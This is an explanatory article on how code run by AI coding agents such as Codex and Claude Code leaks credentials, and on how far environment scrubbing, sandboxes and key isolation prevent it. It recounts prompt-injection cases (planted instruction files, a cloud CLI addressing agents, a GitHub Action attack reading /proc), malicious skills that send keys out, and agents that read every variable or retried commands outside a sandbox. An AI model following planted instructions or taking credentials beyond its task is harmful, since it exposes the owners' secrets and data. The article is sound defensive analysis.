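# Do stripped environments and key isolation stop AI agents' code from leaking credentials?

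## What is at risk when an AI agent runs code

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly reads material, chooses an action, and has a computer carry it out. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code edit files, install software and run tests this way. The computers they work on usually hold credentials, also called secrets, which are values such as API keys, access tokens, passwords and private keys that prove a right of access. Code that an agent writes or starts can often read these values and send them elsewhere.

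Developers commonly protect credentials in two ways. They can strip the environment, which means removing secrets from what the code receives when it starts. Or they can isolate the key, so that a separate process, out of the code's reach, holds the real value and adds it to outgoing requests. Whether either defence is enough depends on which of several quite different risks the developer wants to prevent.

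### Why possession is enough

An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to show that it may use the service. An access token serves the same purpose, but usually for a limited time and a limited set of actions.

Most of these strings are bearer tokens. The internet standard *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (RFC 6750; Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that gives every holder the same powers, without requiring them to prove possession of a cryptographic key. The program puts the token in the "Authorization" line of its request, after the word "Bearer". If the token is genuine, has not expired or been revoked, and covers the requested action, the server serves the request without checking who sent it. Encrypting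 the connection stops eavesdroppers from reading the token, but it doesn't stop a program at either end that already has the token from using it. Jones and Hardt therefore treat keeping tokens away from unintended parties as the primary security consideration, which underlies all their other advice.

Their standard grew out of OAuth, a protocol through which a person grants an application limited access to an account, but the logic carries over to plain API keys. Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing API keys* classes them as bearer credentials too, and warns of unexpected charges and unauthorised access to data if they become public. Some Google Cloud keys act for a service account, an account that belongs to a program and not to a person. Whoever steals one of those can reach everything that the service account can. (Sender-constrained tokens, which work only together with a private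 key held by the rightful user, avoid the problem, but ordinary API keys are not of that kind.)

### One step of an agent

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history. The machine holds three secrets. Two are in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. One of these is a model API key, which pays for calls to the language model, and the other is a GitHub token with write access, which lets the developer upload changes to the site that hosts the code. The third secret is the password to the production database, which holds the live customer records, and it is in a file named .env in the project folder.

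This setup is not careless by ordinary standards. Google's *Best practices for securely using API keys* tells developers to keep keys out of their code and put them in environment variables or in files outside the application. Storing them in a .env file inside the project folder is a little looser than this advice, but common. Endor Labs, a software security company, notes that such files often hold real secrets and that coding assistants read them along with the rest of the project.

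The agent program, which is the trusted software around the model, sends the model a prompt containing the developer's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that in OpenAI's Codex the model then returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to run the test suite from the command line. Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026), in *From model to agent*, state that a model only proposes a command and other software has to execute it.

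The agent program starts the test runner as a subprocess, a new program under its control. According to the Linux manual's *environ(7)*, a child process inherits a copy of its parent's environment. Python's standard way of starting a subprocess also passes on this copy unless the programmer supplies a different set of variables. By default, the test runner therefore receives the model key and the GitHub token, though it needs neither. It can also open the .env file because it runs with the developer's permissions. If the machine has unrestricted internet access, the test runner can send what it finds to any address that will accept it.

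When the command finishes, the agent program appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating until the model stops requesting tool calls. This return path matters as much for secrets as the subprocess does, because the model reads anything the command prints. Codex, as Bolin describes it, resends the whole conversation with every request, so a password that appears once in an error message goes to the model's provider each time until the agent program condenses the history. The model can also repeat the password. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026), a proposal for keeping secrets away from agents, points out that a model can summarise or transform a credential, or pass it along in the parameters of a later command. A filter that looks for the exact string would miss some of these disclosures.

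A secret can leak in two separate ways. The code can read the secret and send it out without it ever entering the model's context, or the secret can enter the context and appear in the model's output.

### Injection, hostile code and plain error

In a prompt injection, the model follows text in material the agent reads as if it were an instruction from the user. This works because instructions and data reach the model in the same stream of text, and nothing reliably separates them. The attacker does not need access to the agent. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, describes the indirect form, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or document and waits for an agent to retrieve it. For the agent with the failing test, the planted text could be in a bug report, a code comment or a library's documentation.

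Malicious instructions could also sit in the output of a command. In December 2026 a developer found that the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud provider, returned a 7,153-byte block of English text addressed to AI agents in response to ordinary queries. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the text instructed the agent to send back the computer's login name, its public IP address, the address of the code repository and the agent's own operating instructions, along with details from environment variables and configuration files. The company called this a countermeasure against automated abuse and said it would stop. The text contained no request for keys, and there is no evidence that any agent complied. But the developer's checks indicated that it came from Alibaba Cloud's own service, with a valid certificate,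 so an agent that trusted only genuine responses from known companies would have accepted it. Malicious instructions can also be in a project's files. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) describes a flaw that let crafted files make Amazon's coding agent send out sensitive data once a user had opened the project and messaged the agent.

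Malicious third-party code can steal credentials even if the model resists every prompt injection. Agents install packages, which are bundles of code that other people wrote, because most software is built that way. A malicious package runs with the same rights as the subprocess and can read the environment and the .env file directly. Kim and colleagues list this risk separately from prompt injection because the harmful material is not a prompt. Jin and colleagues cite recent compromises of axios and litellm, two packages that other software depends on. Reviewing code beforehand does not always help. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw that researchers at AIR Security disclosed in September 2026 in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Marketplaces fix each plugin to one reviewed version of its code. The four agents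 requested that version but never verified that they had received it.

The two can also work together. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the company Forever Security found an instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder that told a coding agent to install a known malicious package. Forever stopped the agent before any code ran but could not determine how the file got there. In the company's own tests, similar files hijacked both Codex and Claude Code.

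Agents can also leak credentials without an attacker. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, observes that a coding agent works as the developer, with the developer's credentials. If a powerful token has been in a configuration file for six months, a human colleague would probably recognise that it is unrelated to the task, but an agent trying to get past an obstacle may use it. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a routine code review in which the assistant could not find its configuration file, read all of the computer's variables instead, and leaked live passwords. Convenience features can also expose credentials. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports that researchers linked 2,539 distinct secrets in public repositories to command approvals saved by Claude Code.

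The developer with the failing test could lose data without anyone intending harm. Suppose the test fails because it cannot reach a database, and the model finds a working password in the .env file and runs the tests against production. Test suites often delete their data when they finish, so the run could delete customer records even though no credential leaked.

### From introduction to persistence

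Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) arrange such failures into a chain of five stages in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. They work for Corvic, which makes a vault for agents' credentials, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, but the chain is useful regardless of the product's merits.

1. Introduction: a reusable secret enters the system, in a user's message, a prompt template, a source file, a tool definition or a server's configuration.
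2. Propagation: the system copies it into the model's context, the conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code or error messages.
3. Trigger: prompt injection, a malicious response from a tool, or an ordinary mistake by the model leads to a request for disclosure or misuse.
4. Execution: a token with broad privileges authorises the action, which may be reading, writing, deleting, publishing, spending on computing power, or moving on into other systems.
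5. Persistence: a long-lived bearer token goes on working outside the original agent, session or company.

("Execution" here means the exercise of the key's authority, not the running of code.)

The database password can go through all five. The developer writes it into the .env file. When a connection fails, the error message includes the password, which then enters the conversation and a log. A planted sentence in a library's documentation leads the agent to attach that log to a public bug report. A stranger uses the password to log in to the database and copy the customer table, and can do so again until someone changes the password.

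Kenney and colleagues argue that good design can remove introduction and propagation. If no reusable credential enters the model's context or the running code's surroundings, most of the places that would have kept a copy never receive one. Triggers are harder to remove because no published defence fully prevents prompt injection. Custody alone cannot prevent execution and persistence, they say, because an agent that holds no secret can still invoke an operation that is both authorised and destructive. They conclude that keeping credentials in a vault is "necessary rather than sufficient".

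This seems right about execution but probably too pessimistic about persistence, since an attacker can't replay a key that never leaked. The team's own threat ratings, which are expert judgments rather than measurements, fit that reading better than the text does. On a scale that runs to 25, they lower the replay of long-lived tokens from 20 to 8 once a vault is in place, but lower the danger of an over-privileged connection only from 20 to 15. The chain also fits hostile packages rather loosely, because a malicious package can go straight from introduction to theft by opening the .env file, before any secret spreads into logs and histories.

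### Four harms

When someone asks whether a defence suffices, they could have any of four harms in mind.

One risk is that code or a model that should not have the key reads it. This may cause no harm, but if the key is a bearer token, the owner can no longer be sure who can act in their name, so it is prudent to replace it.

Exfiltration occurs when a key reaches a place where an unauthorised party can read it. The code may send the key directly to an attacker's server, but the key may also end up in a commit to a public repository, a log file, or the agent's own reply.

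Code can misuse a key without learning its value, by getting a program that holds the key to do something the owner did not want. With the GitHub token, the code could have a change with a hidden flaw uploaded. With the model key, it could run up an enormous bill.

A thief can keep using a stolen key until it expires or someone changes it, so the damage depends partly on how long that takes. A token that expires within the hour gives the thief far less time than a password that nobody has changed in years.

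A key cannot leave the machine unless something has read it, and a thief cannot keep using it elsewhere unless it has left. A defence that prevented reading would therefore also prevent theft and later reuse. It would not prevent misuse, which requires only that the key be available for use. Fixing the test should require neither the GitHub token nor the production password, so the developer could remove both from the machine before the agent starts. The agent program needs the model key at every turn of the loop, but the code it starts does not.

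## How secrets leak from agent-run code

The developer with the failing test kept secrets in environment variables and in a .env file. Most working computers hold secrets in other places too, and code with the developer's permissions can usually read them all. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this access "ambient authority", an older term from computer security.

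### Where secrets sit and where they go

Many developers set keys as environment variables in a shell profile, a script that runs whenever they open a terminal. Each key is then in a readable file and in the environment of every program that the terminal starts. Private keys for logging in to other machines are usually in their own folder. Cloud providers' command-line tools also store access keys in a file, or keep the user signed in, so the user doesn't have to type a password for each command.

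An agent can use such a session without looking for a key. *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials* (Smith, 2026) describes an engineer who was doing design work with an agent on a work laptop that was already signed in to Amazon's cloud. The agent needed details about the cloud environment, so it used the engineer's credentials. This is a single anecdote from a customer of HYPR, which sells a product for controlling what agents may do, but any program on that laptop could have used the credentials in the same way.

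Secrets also end up in places where nobody meant to store them, such as command histories, temporary files, caches and logs. Chen and colleagues found an add-on for packaging Mac applications that wrote a private signing key to a temporary folder, which every user of the machine can read on most Unix systems. Other add-ons passed passwords as command-line arguments, the words after a command's name. Programs on the same machine can list those arguments, and some agent programs log them.

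Once code has read a secret, the damage depends on where it goes next.

| Where the secret ends up | How it gets there | Who can then read it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's context | A command prints it, or the agent opens a file that contains it | The model's provider, and anyone who can get the agent to repeat it |
| A transcript or log | The agent program saves the conversation or the command | Anyone with access to the saved file |
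| Generated code | The model writes the value into a script | Everyone who receives the script |
| A commit or a published package | A file containing the secret goes up with the rest of the project | The public, if the project is public |
| An outside server | Code sends it there | Whoever runs the server |

### 17,022 agent skills

The most careful measurement of these leaks covers skills, which are add-ons for agents that people share through public marketplaces. A skill consists of written instructions for the model, usually with scripts for the agent to run. On 12 February 2026, Chen and colleagues took a snapshot of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a large marketplace, and studied a random tenth of them (17,022).

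They began by searching the instructions and scripts for signs of credentials, such as the prefixes providers use for their keys. They excluded about half of the sample, which showed none. Software then checked whether the credentials in the rest were going somewhere risky. In scripts, it looked for credentials going into a network request, a log line or a file. In the written instructions, it looked for a credential mentioned close to a verb such as "send" or "store", or for wording typical of prompt injection or of attempts to trick a user. This left 3,156 candidates.

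The researchers ran each candidate skill in its own container, with Claude Code as the agent. They put fake keys in the environment variables, in configuration files and, where the skill asked for them, in its arguments. Every fake key carried a marker unique to that skill, so the researchers could recognise it wherever it appeared. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times on a task whose material included a planted instruction to reveal the key. The researchers sent 1,427 skills to human review because signs of a leak appeared in at least two of the ordinary runs or at least one of the runs with the planted instruction.

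Many skills have a good reason to send a key somewhere, since a skill that fetches a user's email has to log in. Three of the researchers therefore compared what each skill did with what its documentation promised. They judged 907 skills harmless. The remaining 520, or 3.1% of the sample, contained 1,708 separate issues. Of these skills, 437 were carelessly written and 83 were malicious.

If the sample is typical, the whole marketplace held about 5,200 leaking skills. The true number is probably higher, because the code analysis lost track of a key when a script copied it to another variable and each run stopped after two minutes. The researchers counted skills rather than installations, so the estimate doesn't measure how many people the leaks exposed. They also tested only one marketplace and one agent, with its default settings.

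### Why printing a key leaks it

Most issues in the careless skills came from code that printed or otherwise displayed a sensitive value, typically because its author had been debugging and forgot to delete the line. This happened in 1,007 of the 1,371 issues (73.5%) found in the 437 careless skills, or 59% of all 1,708 issues, including the malicious ones.

Printing a key is a minor lapse in ordinary software, where the value appears in the developer's own terminal and scrolls away. An agent program, however, feeds a command's output back to the model, so the key stays in the conversation, and a later question or planted instruction can get the model to repeat it. In a skill for Google's office software, one leftover line of code printed both an access token and a refresh token, which is used to get new access tokens when old ones expire. The researchers confirmed that leak in the sandbox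 with planted text.

One recommendation is for agent programs to remove recognisable keys from the output before the model receives it. This should work for keys with a standard format, but it would help much less with a password that looks like an ordinary word.

Another 107 skills had credentials written directly into their source code or documentation, where anyone who downloaded the skill could read them. In 72% of these cases the project's history mentioned an AI coding assistant, and Chen and colleagues suggest that such assistants spread the practice. But they give no matching figure for skills without leaks, and 72% could be the normal rate, since people who write add-ons for coding agents presumably use coding agents a great deal. Even after developers deleted the keys from their repositories, the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which are copies that other people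 had made.

### What "immediately exploitable" means

The study's abstract describes 89.6% of leaked credentials as immediately exploitable, but that figure is the share of affected skills (466 of 520). A skill counted as exploitable if a credential leaked through at least one channel while the skill ran, without special privileges. The most common channel was printed output, found in 394 skills. In 68 skills, the code sent credentials to an attacker-controlled server.

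A key that has reached an attacker's server is already stolen, whereas a stranger still has to extract a key from the model's context. The 54 skills that did not count had keys in their public source code that never surfaced at run time. Anyone could copy those keys without running anything, which arguably makes them the easiest to exploit.

Chen and colleagues also write that the 466 leaked "during normal execution", but their own classification doesn't fit this well. It puts 237 of the 520 skills in a group that behaved properly on ordinary tasks and leaked a key only when the material contained a planted instruction. At most 283, a little over half, leaked in ordinary use without an attacker's help at the time.

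### Packages that steal

The 83 malicious skills show how a hostile package steals credentials. One of them, weather-data-fetcher, offered weather forecasts, but its script read the user's credential file and sent the contents to an attacker's address. Another, bybit-trading, contained a disguised command that downloaded a script from an attacker's server and ran it. The script imitated the Mac's password window to collect the user's password, and watched the clipboard for keys. Removing secrets from files and variables would not have stopped that part of the attack, because the user supplied the secret by hand.

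Chen and colleagues found that only 16 of the malicious skills stole credentials directly, whether from variables, from private key files or by deception. In 55, the code let the attacker run commands on the machine remotely. This is at least as bad for the owner's secrets, since the attacker can then search everywhere the user's account can read.

Reviewers can easily miss such code. Of the 520 affected skills, which include both careless and malicious ones, 397 had leaks that were visible only when someone read the instructions and the scripts together. For example, the instructions might tell the agent to pass the user's password to a function, which looks reasonable, but the function then sends it to an address that isn't in the instructions. Attackers also republish payloads that work. The researchers traced one malicious payload to 330 files in 70 repositories, under 15 different skill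 names.

SkillsMP removed all 83 skills after the researchers reported them. These skills were malicious from the start, so a suspicious user could at least have declined to install them. When an attacker takes over an established package, as happened with axios and litellm, the malicious code arrives in software the developer already trusts.

### An agent that read every variable

In November 2026, an AI assistant that could not find its configuration file read all of the computer's environment variables instead. According to Udinmwen, it leaked production passwords and tokens for human-resources systems, although it was not running hostile code. It had also repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions. Earlier warnings had not changed its behavior, which Udinmwen attributes to agents' lack of institutional memory.

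Listing every environment variable is a normal way to look for a missing setting, and it takes one short command. But the command prints values as well as names, so an agent that needs one harmless setting also receives every password stored in the other variables. The same happens when an agent opens a whole configuration file to find one line. Listing the variables would do no harm if none of them contained secrets.

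The behaviour in this incident is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the skills study's. It rests at least partly on the assistant's own admission, and models can be wrong about what they did. TechRadar also tagged the article with a product of NordLayer, a security company, so the account may have come from a vendor.

### Saved approvals in public repositories

Claude Code's "don't ask again" option leaked secrets through a file that few users would think to check. When a user permanently approves a command, Claude Code stores the approval as a rule in a settings file inside the project folder, and the rule is often the complete command, verbatim. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben*, gives the example of a developer who asks the agent to look something up in a test database. The agent proposes a command that includes the database password,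 the developer permanently approves it, and the password is saved in the file as plain text.

According to Anthropic's documentation, the file applies only to one project on one machine. To keep it there, Claude Code adds it to a list of files that Git, the version-control system, ignores on that computer. As Cornelißen explains, someone who copies the project to another computer does not get this list. The list also has no effect if the file was already committed, because Git keeps tracking files that are in the repository. Each new approval is then added to the tracked file without any warning to the user.

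Apiiro, a software security company, searched public GitHub repositories in the first days of November 2026 to see how often this had happened. News reports of its totals seem to conflict. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) gives 2,539 credentials in 1,994 repositories. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 secrets in the settings files and another 1,160 elsewhere, a total of 2,282.

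The breakdown in IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026), a Japanese report on the research, explains the difference. The 1,122 figure is the number of files, which held 1,379 different secrets. Adding the other 1,160 gives the total of 2,539.

| Where Apiiro found the secrets | Secrets |
|---|---|
| Current copies of the local settings file (1,122 of 104,185 copies) | 1,379 |
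| Only in older versions of that file, in Git's history | 734 |
| Elsewhere, including shared settings files and saved agent conversations (by subtraction) | 426 |
| Total, in 1,994 repositories | 2,539 |

The current approval files, which the headlines focused on, account for a little over half of the total. Many of the rest were in old versions, which remain in a repository's history after someone deletes the file.

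Some of the secrets would give broad access. Among the 1,379 secrets, IT Post lists 379 database passwords, 43 logins for public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. One was the owner's password to the database of a medical-records application. In half of the affected repositories, the settings file had been public for at least 217 days. The danger also grows with use, because approvals accumulate in the file. Cornelißen reports that one in ten settings files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes.

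Apiiro, which sells security products, did not test any of the credentials. It counted a value as real if it matched a provider's key format or appeared with the address of a public server, so some of the 2,539 may have expired. One company that Apiiro alerted confirmed that its key still worked. The search also cannot show how many Claude Code users have secrets in their settings, because it covered only files that the ignore list had missed and that had reached a public repository, not files in private repositories or on laptops.

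Boris Cherny, Anthropic's head of Claude Code, disputed part of the explanation in a comment reproduced in Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). He argued that Claude Code automatically has Git ignore the file when creating it, so users must have created and committed these copies by hand. His conclusion does not follow, because the ignore list has gaps. Apiiro traced the history of 1,105 repositories and found that in 539 of them, a commit naming Claude as co-author had changed the file. The agent at least took part in those repositories, though a user may have told it to commit everything.

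Cherny added that Claude Code had not previously removed secrets from saved commands and that his team was looking into prevention. He advised users to turn on secret scanning and switch to auto mode, in which the program approves most commands without asking. When a reader pointed out that auto mode still sometimes asks about a sensitive command, and could then save it in the same way, Cherny replied "good catch". Users had reported the problem as early as August 2025, but a bot closed that report in January after 60 days without activity.

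Secret scanners miss a substantial share of these leaks. Apiiro ran two widely used scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, over the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog 643. Both missed 215, so a developer who used both tools would have caught about four in five. Scanners are good at spotting keys with a known format, but a database password in the middle of a command can look like any other word. The comparison relies on Apiiro's own judgement of what counts as a secret, which may favour Apiiro somewhat. A simpler precaution is to refer to a password by the name of an environment variable. The saved rule then contains only the name, though the code still needs access to the variable.

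The same file has also reached npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. If a project is itself a package, its author may publish the settings file along with the code. *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)* reports that Lakera, another security company, monitored about 46,500 packages and found the file in 428 of them. Roughly one settings file in 13 contained live credentials, affecting 30 packages. That rate is far above the 1.1% that Apiiro found on GitHub, but the companies looked at different populations and may have used different criteria, so neither rate is a good estimate for projects in general.

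### When the agent does the publishing

Secrets can leak in forms that a text scanner will not recognise, such as screenshots. *PixelLeak*, a September 2026 report from the security software vendor Glow, describes agents that developers had asked to summarise their changes, attach screenshots and submit the work for review. The agents put the screenshots where anyone could see them. Glow found more than 13,000 internal images on GitHub from developers at over 300 organisations, and reports that the exposed material included secrets, personal data and live administrator access. The 13,000 figure covers all the internal images Glow found, most of which may not contain a credential.

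Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents*, also from a vendor, recounts another case, in which a security researcher put a decoy API key and a decoy database password in a .env file and recorded the traffic of Grok Build, xAI's coding agent. The agent was uploading entire repositories to cloud storage, and the traffic contained both decoys, unaltered. Cleaning the test runner's environment would not have prevented this leak, because the decoys were in the project folder that the agent uploaded.

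## Removing secrets from the environment

An agent program starts every command the model proposes, so it can withhold environment variables that hold secrets. A test runner that never receives the GitHub token cannot print it by accident, and a malicious package running inside it will not find the token among the variables. How well this works depends on how the agent program recognises secrets and how many other ways the test runner can get the token.

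### How Codex builds an environment

Codex has a group of settings for this, the shell environment policy. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, it controls the variables that Codex passes to any subprocess it launches. Vaughan, in *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy*, a guide for practitioners, gives the order of the steps:

1. Inherit. Codex starts with all of its own variables, with a small core (such as the search path for programs, the home folder, the user's name and the language settings), or with nothing.
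2. Filter by name. It removes every variable whose name contains KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, in upper or lower case.
3. Exclude by pattern. It removes variables that match the developer's own patterns, such as every name that starts with AWS_.
4. Allow by list. If the developer has written an allowlist, Codex discards every variable that is not on it.
5. Add back. Codex sets any variables whose values the developer has written into the configuration.

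The order matters because an allowlist can only keep a variable that has survived the earlier steps. One of Vaughan's sample configurations is meant to let a tool log in to Sentry, an error-tracking service. It starts from the core set, switches off the name filter and puts the Sentry token on the allowlist. But the core set never contained the token, so by Vaughan's account of the steps, the tool would not receive it. The developer would have to start from the full environment or add the token back at the end. An empty allowlist is more dangerous than this mistake, which only breaks a tool, because Codex treats an empty list as no list and lets everything through.

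Relying on the defaults is also unwise. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* defines each setting in the policy but gives no defaults. Vaughan reports that, as of April 2026, Codex starts from the full environment and applies the name filter unless the developer turns it off. Codex used to start from the core set, so the default has already changed once. Anyone who depends on the filter should specify both the starting environment and the filter in the configuration.

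### Six variables

Suppose the developer with the failing test has six variables set in the terminal. One of them, DATABASE_URL, is the address of a test database and includes the user name and password. The table compares the name filter, applied to the full environment, with an allowlist that contains only PATH and HOME.

| Variable | What it holds | Name filter | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATH | The folders in which to look for programs | Kept | Kept |
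| HOME | The location of the user's home folder | Kept | Kept |
| OPENAI_API_KEY | The model key | Removed | Removed |
| GITHUB_TOKEN | The GitHub token with write access | Removed | Removed |
| DATABASE_URL | The test database's address and password | Kept | Removed |
| TOKENIZERS_PARALLELISM | A performance setting for a text-processing library | Removed | Removed |

The name filter removes a harmless performance setting because its name contains TOKEN. More seriously, it keeps the database password, because nothing in the name DATABASE_URL suggests one. Extra patterns help only if someone thinks of the right ones. Vaughan counts database connection strings among the secrets that terminals routinely hold. His suggested setup for everyday development adds patterns for cloud providers, passwords and credentials, but none of them would catch DATABASE_URL.

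The allowlist drops the database address even if nobody foresaw the problem, and it would also drop a secret that the developer later adds under an unusual name. Bernstein, a program that runs coding agents, uses this approach. It builds a fresh set of variables for the agent, which excludes a database address unless the user adds it.

Removing secrets from the environment also stops some tools from working. The test might now fail because the test suite can't connect to its database. Such failures can be hard to diagnose. Vaughan cites a bug report about Codex's name filter in which tools that needed a token reported only that authentication had failed, with no indication that Codex had removed the token.

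A broken tool can also undo the protection, because an agent that cannot connect to the test database may use the production password in the .env file instead. It is safer to add DATABASE_URL back with a purpose-made value, such as the password of a disposable database with no real data. The test can then run, and a leak of that password would do little harm.

### Claude Code's scrub

Claude Code has a single switch instead of a sequence of rules. According to Anthropic, when a developer sets the variable CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB to 1, Claude Code strips credentials from the environment of shell commands, hooks and local MCP servers. Hooks are scripts that run automatically at fixed points in a session, and local MCP servers are helper programs that give the agent extra tools.

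The scrub recognises a credential by the variable's name or by its value, so it can remove a key stored under an uninformative name. According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, the switch covers Anthropic and cloud provider credentials, any other variable that Claude Code recognises as a credential, and credentials inside package registry addresses. The entry does not mention database addresses, though one that contains a password has much the same form as those registry addresses. A developer who needs DATABASE_URL removed should check whether subprocesses still receive it.

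Of the six variables, GITHUB_TOKEN would stay, because the scrub deliberately leaves GitHub tokens and proxy settings in place. Anthropic explains in its release notes that scripts may still need to call GitHub's API. That makes sense for a bot that labels bug reports, but in the case of the developer with the failing test, it leaves the code with a token that can upload changes to the project. Proxy settings, which tell programs where to send their traffic, can also contain a secret, because a company's proxy address may include a user name and password.

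The developer can remove the GitHub token from shell commands with Claude Code's sandbox, which is off by default. Anthropic explains that the sandbox accepts a list of variables to unset and files to block. It has no built-in list of credentials, so it protects only those the developer names. It also applies only to shell commands, whereas the scrub also covers hooks and MCP servers. To keep the GitHub token from hooks and MCP servers, the developer has to start Claude Code without the token.

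When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude can also ask to run it again outside the sandbox, where the list of withheld variables no longer applies. Depending on the session's mode, a person or a second model reviews the request, but in the mode that bypasses permissions, the retry runs without a prompt. This matters especially for stripped credentials, because a missing token is an obvious reason for a command to fail. A setting turns the retry off.

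### Files and login shells

A clean environment does not protect secrets on disk. The test runner can still open the .env file, the cloud keys in the home folder and the private keys for other machines.

Ordinary file permissions don't protect keys from code the agent runs, because they distinguish between users, not programs. According to Anthropic, Claude Code on Linux keeps its API keys in a file that only its owner can read. Other users of the machine can't read the file, but the test runner can, because it runs as the owner. OpenAI says Codex can store its login either in a file in its settings folder or in the operating system's protected keyring. A developer who strips the model key from the environment may therefore leave a second copy that the test runner can read.

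A login shell can restore stripped variables because it starts by running the user's shell profile, which often sets keys. OpenAI notes that Codex allows login shells by default, so a command that starts one can reload keys the policy removed. The allow_login_shell setting can disable login shells.

The operating system can close the gap by giving the subprocess a different view of the disk. On Linux this is a mount namespace, a private set of files and folders that can leave out whatever the developer chooses. If a program in such a sandbox tries to open the file of Amazon keys, it gets an error saying the file does not exist rather than a refusal, as Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes. On macOS the kernel instead checks each attempt to open a file against a set of rules.

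Developers still have to decide which files to hide. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read nearly the whole computer, and Anthropic warns that this includes credential files. The agent's built-in tool for reading files runs outside the sandbox and follows separate permission rules, so a developer who blocks the .env file for shell commands must also block it for that tool. If a component the sandbox requires is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. Developers who depend on the sandbox should turn on the setting that prevents Claude Code from starting in that case.

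### The parent's own environment

The agent program keeps the variables it withholds from its subprocesses. These include the model key and, if the developer started the program from an ordinary terminal, the GitHub token and the database address.

On Linux, a subprocess can often read the secrets in the agent program's environment. Each running process has a folder under /proc, and one file in that folder contains the environment the process received when it started. Another process belonging to the same user can normally open this file. The agent program generally can't prevent this by deleting the variable after reading its key, because the file still shows the original environment.

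Such reads also happen in ordinary use. The security vendor grith traced Claude Code while it edited a single file and found that it tried to open the environments of 752 running processes. Linux refuses these attempts when the other process belongs to a different user. But the trace suggests that a security monitor could not treat every such read as an attack.

Anthropic wrote in the release notes for its GitHub Action, which runs Claude Code automatically on events in a repository, that scrubbing "removes the read primitive entirely". This is true for an injected command that reads a variable through the shell, but it would not be true for one that reads the environment of its parent process, the agent program. To block that, according to Anthropic, Claude Code on Linux also runs shell commands in a separate PID namespace when the scrub is on. The kernel gives the command its own list of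 processes, which does not include the agent program. As a side effect, commands that list or stop processes no longer see those on the rest of the machine.

The barrier can be weaker inside a container, where many automated jobs run. Claude Code's sandbox normally sets up a fresh copy of /proc for each command, but an unprivileged container does not permit this. Anthropic offers a weaker mode that reuses the container's existing /proc, and warns that this exposes process information that a fresh copy would hide. Running the subprocess under a separate user account can also close the gap, because it protects the agent program's environment and any files that only the developer's account can read.

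None of this helps if the agent program itself reads its environment for an attacker. *Lessons from the Claude Code GitHub Action RCE* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an attack that began with an instruction planted in a bug report. Claude Code read its own process's entry under /proc, found the identity credentials that GitHub had issued to the job, and sent them out in a web address. The attacker could have exchanged them for write access to the action's own source code. Thousands of other repositories run that code, so a malicious change would have reached all of them the next time they used it.

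On Linux, /proc/self/environ shows the environment variables of whichever process reads it. A stripped subprocess would get only its stripped variables. A file-reading tool built into the agent program runs in the parent process, so it would get all of the parent's variables. Stripping the subprocesses' environments can't prevent that, but blocking the tool from opening anything under /proc could.

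Depending on the configuration, the computer running a GitHub workflow may receive the repository's contents, the job's GitHub token, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages, and keys for other companies' services (Microsoft, 2026). Vaughan reports that Anthropic's own example workflow came with a setting that let any GitHub user trigger the agent. The action now turns on environment scrubbing automatically when a workflow admits users without write access.

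The simplest remedy is to start the agent program with fewer secrets in its environment. If the developer starts it from a terminal where the model key is the only secret, neither a subprocess nor a built-in tool can find the GitHub token in the environment. The policy for subprocesses then needs to cover one secret instead of several.

### Credential helpers and cloud machines

A program can also obtain a secret by requesting it from another program. Git can request a stored password from a credential helper, which saves the developer from typing it each time. An SSH agent (unrelated to AI agents) holds private keys and uses them to log in to other machines at a program's request. Such helpers usually respond to any program running under the developer's account. They cannot reliably distinguish the developer's own tools from a test runner that a malicious package has taken over.

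Many helpers take requests through a Unix socket, a local connection point that looks like a file. A sandbox can block access to the socket, but Anthropic notes that Claude Code's sandbox does this on Linux only if the user has installed an optional filter. Running the agent in a virtual machine or under a separate user account isolates it further, because the helper and its stored passwords stay in the developer's account.

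These barriers interfere with ordinary tools, which pushes users to make exceptions. On macOS, the command-line tools for GitHub and Google Cloud can fail inside Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic suggests running them outside it, where they have the user's full access and their own stored credentials. A narrow exception for one command is better than a broad one, but both let the agent use the login that the sandbox was hiding.

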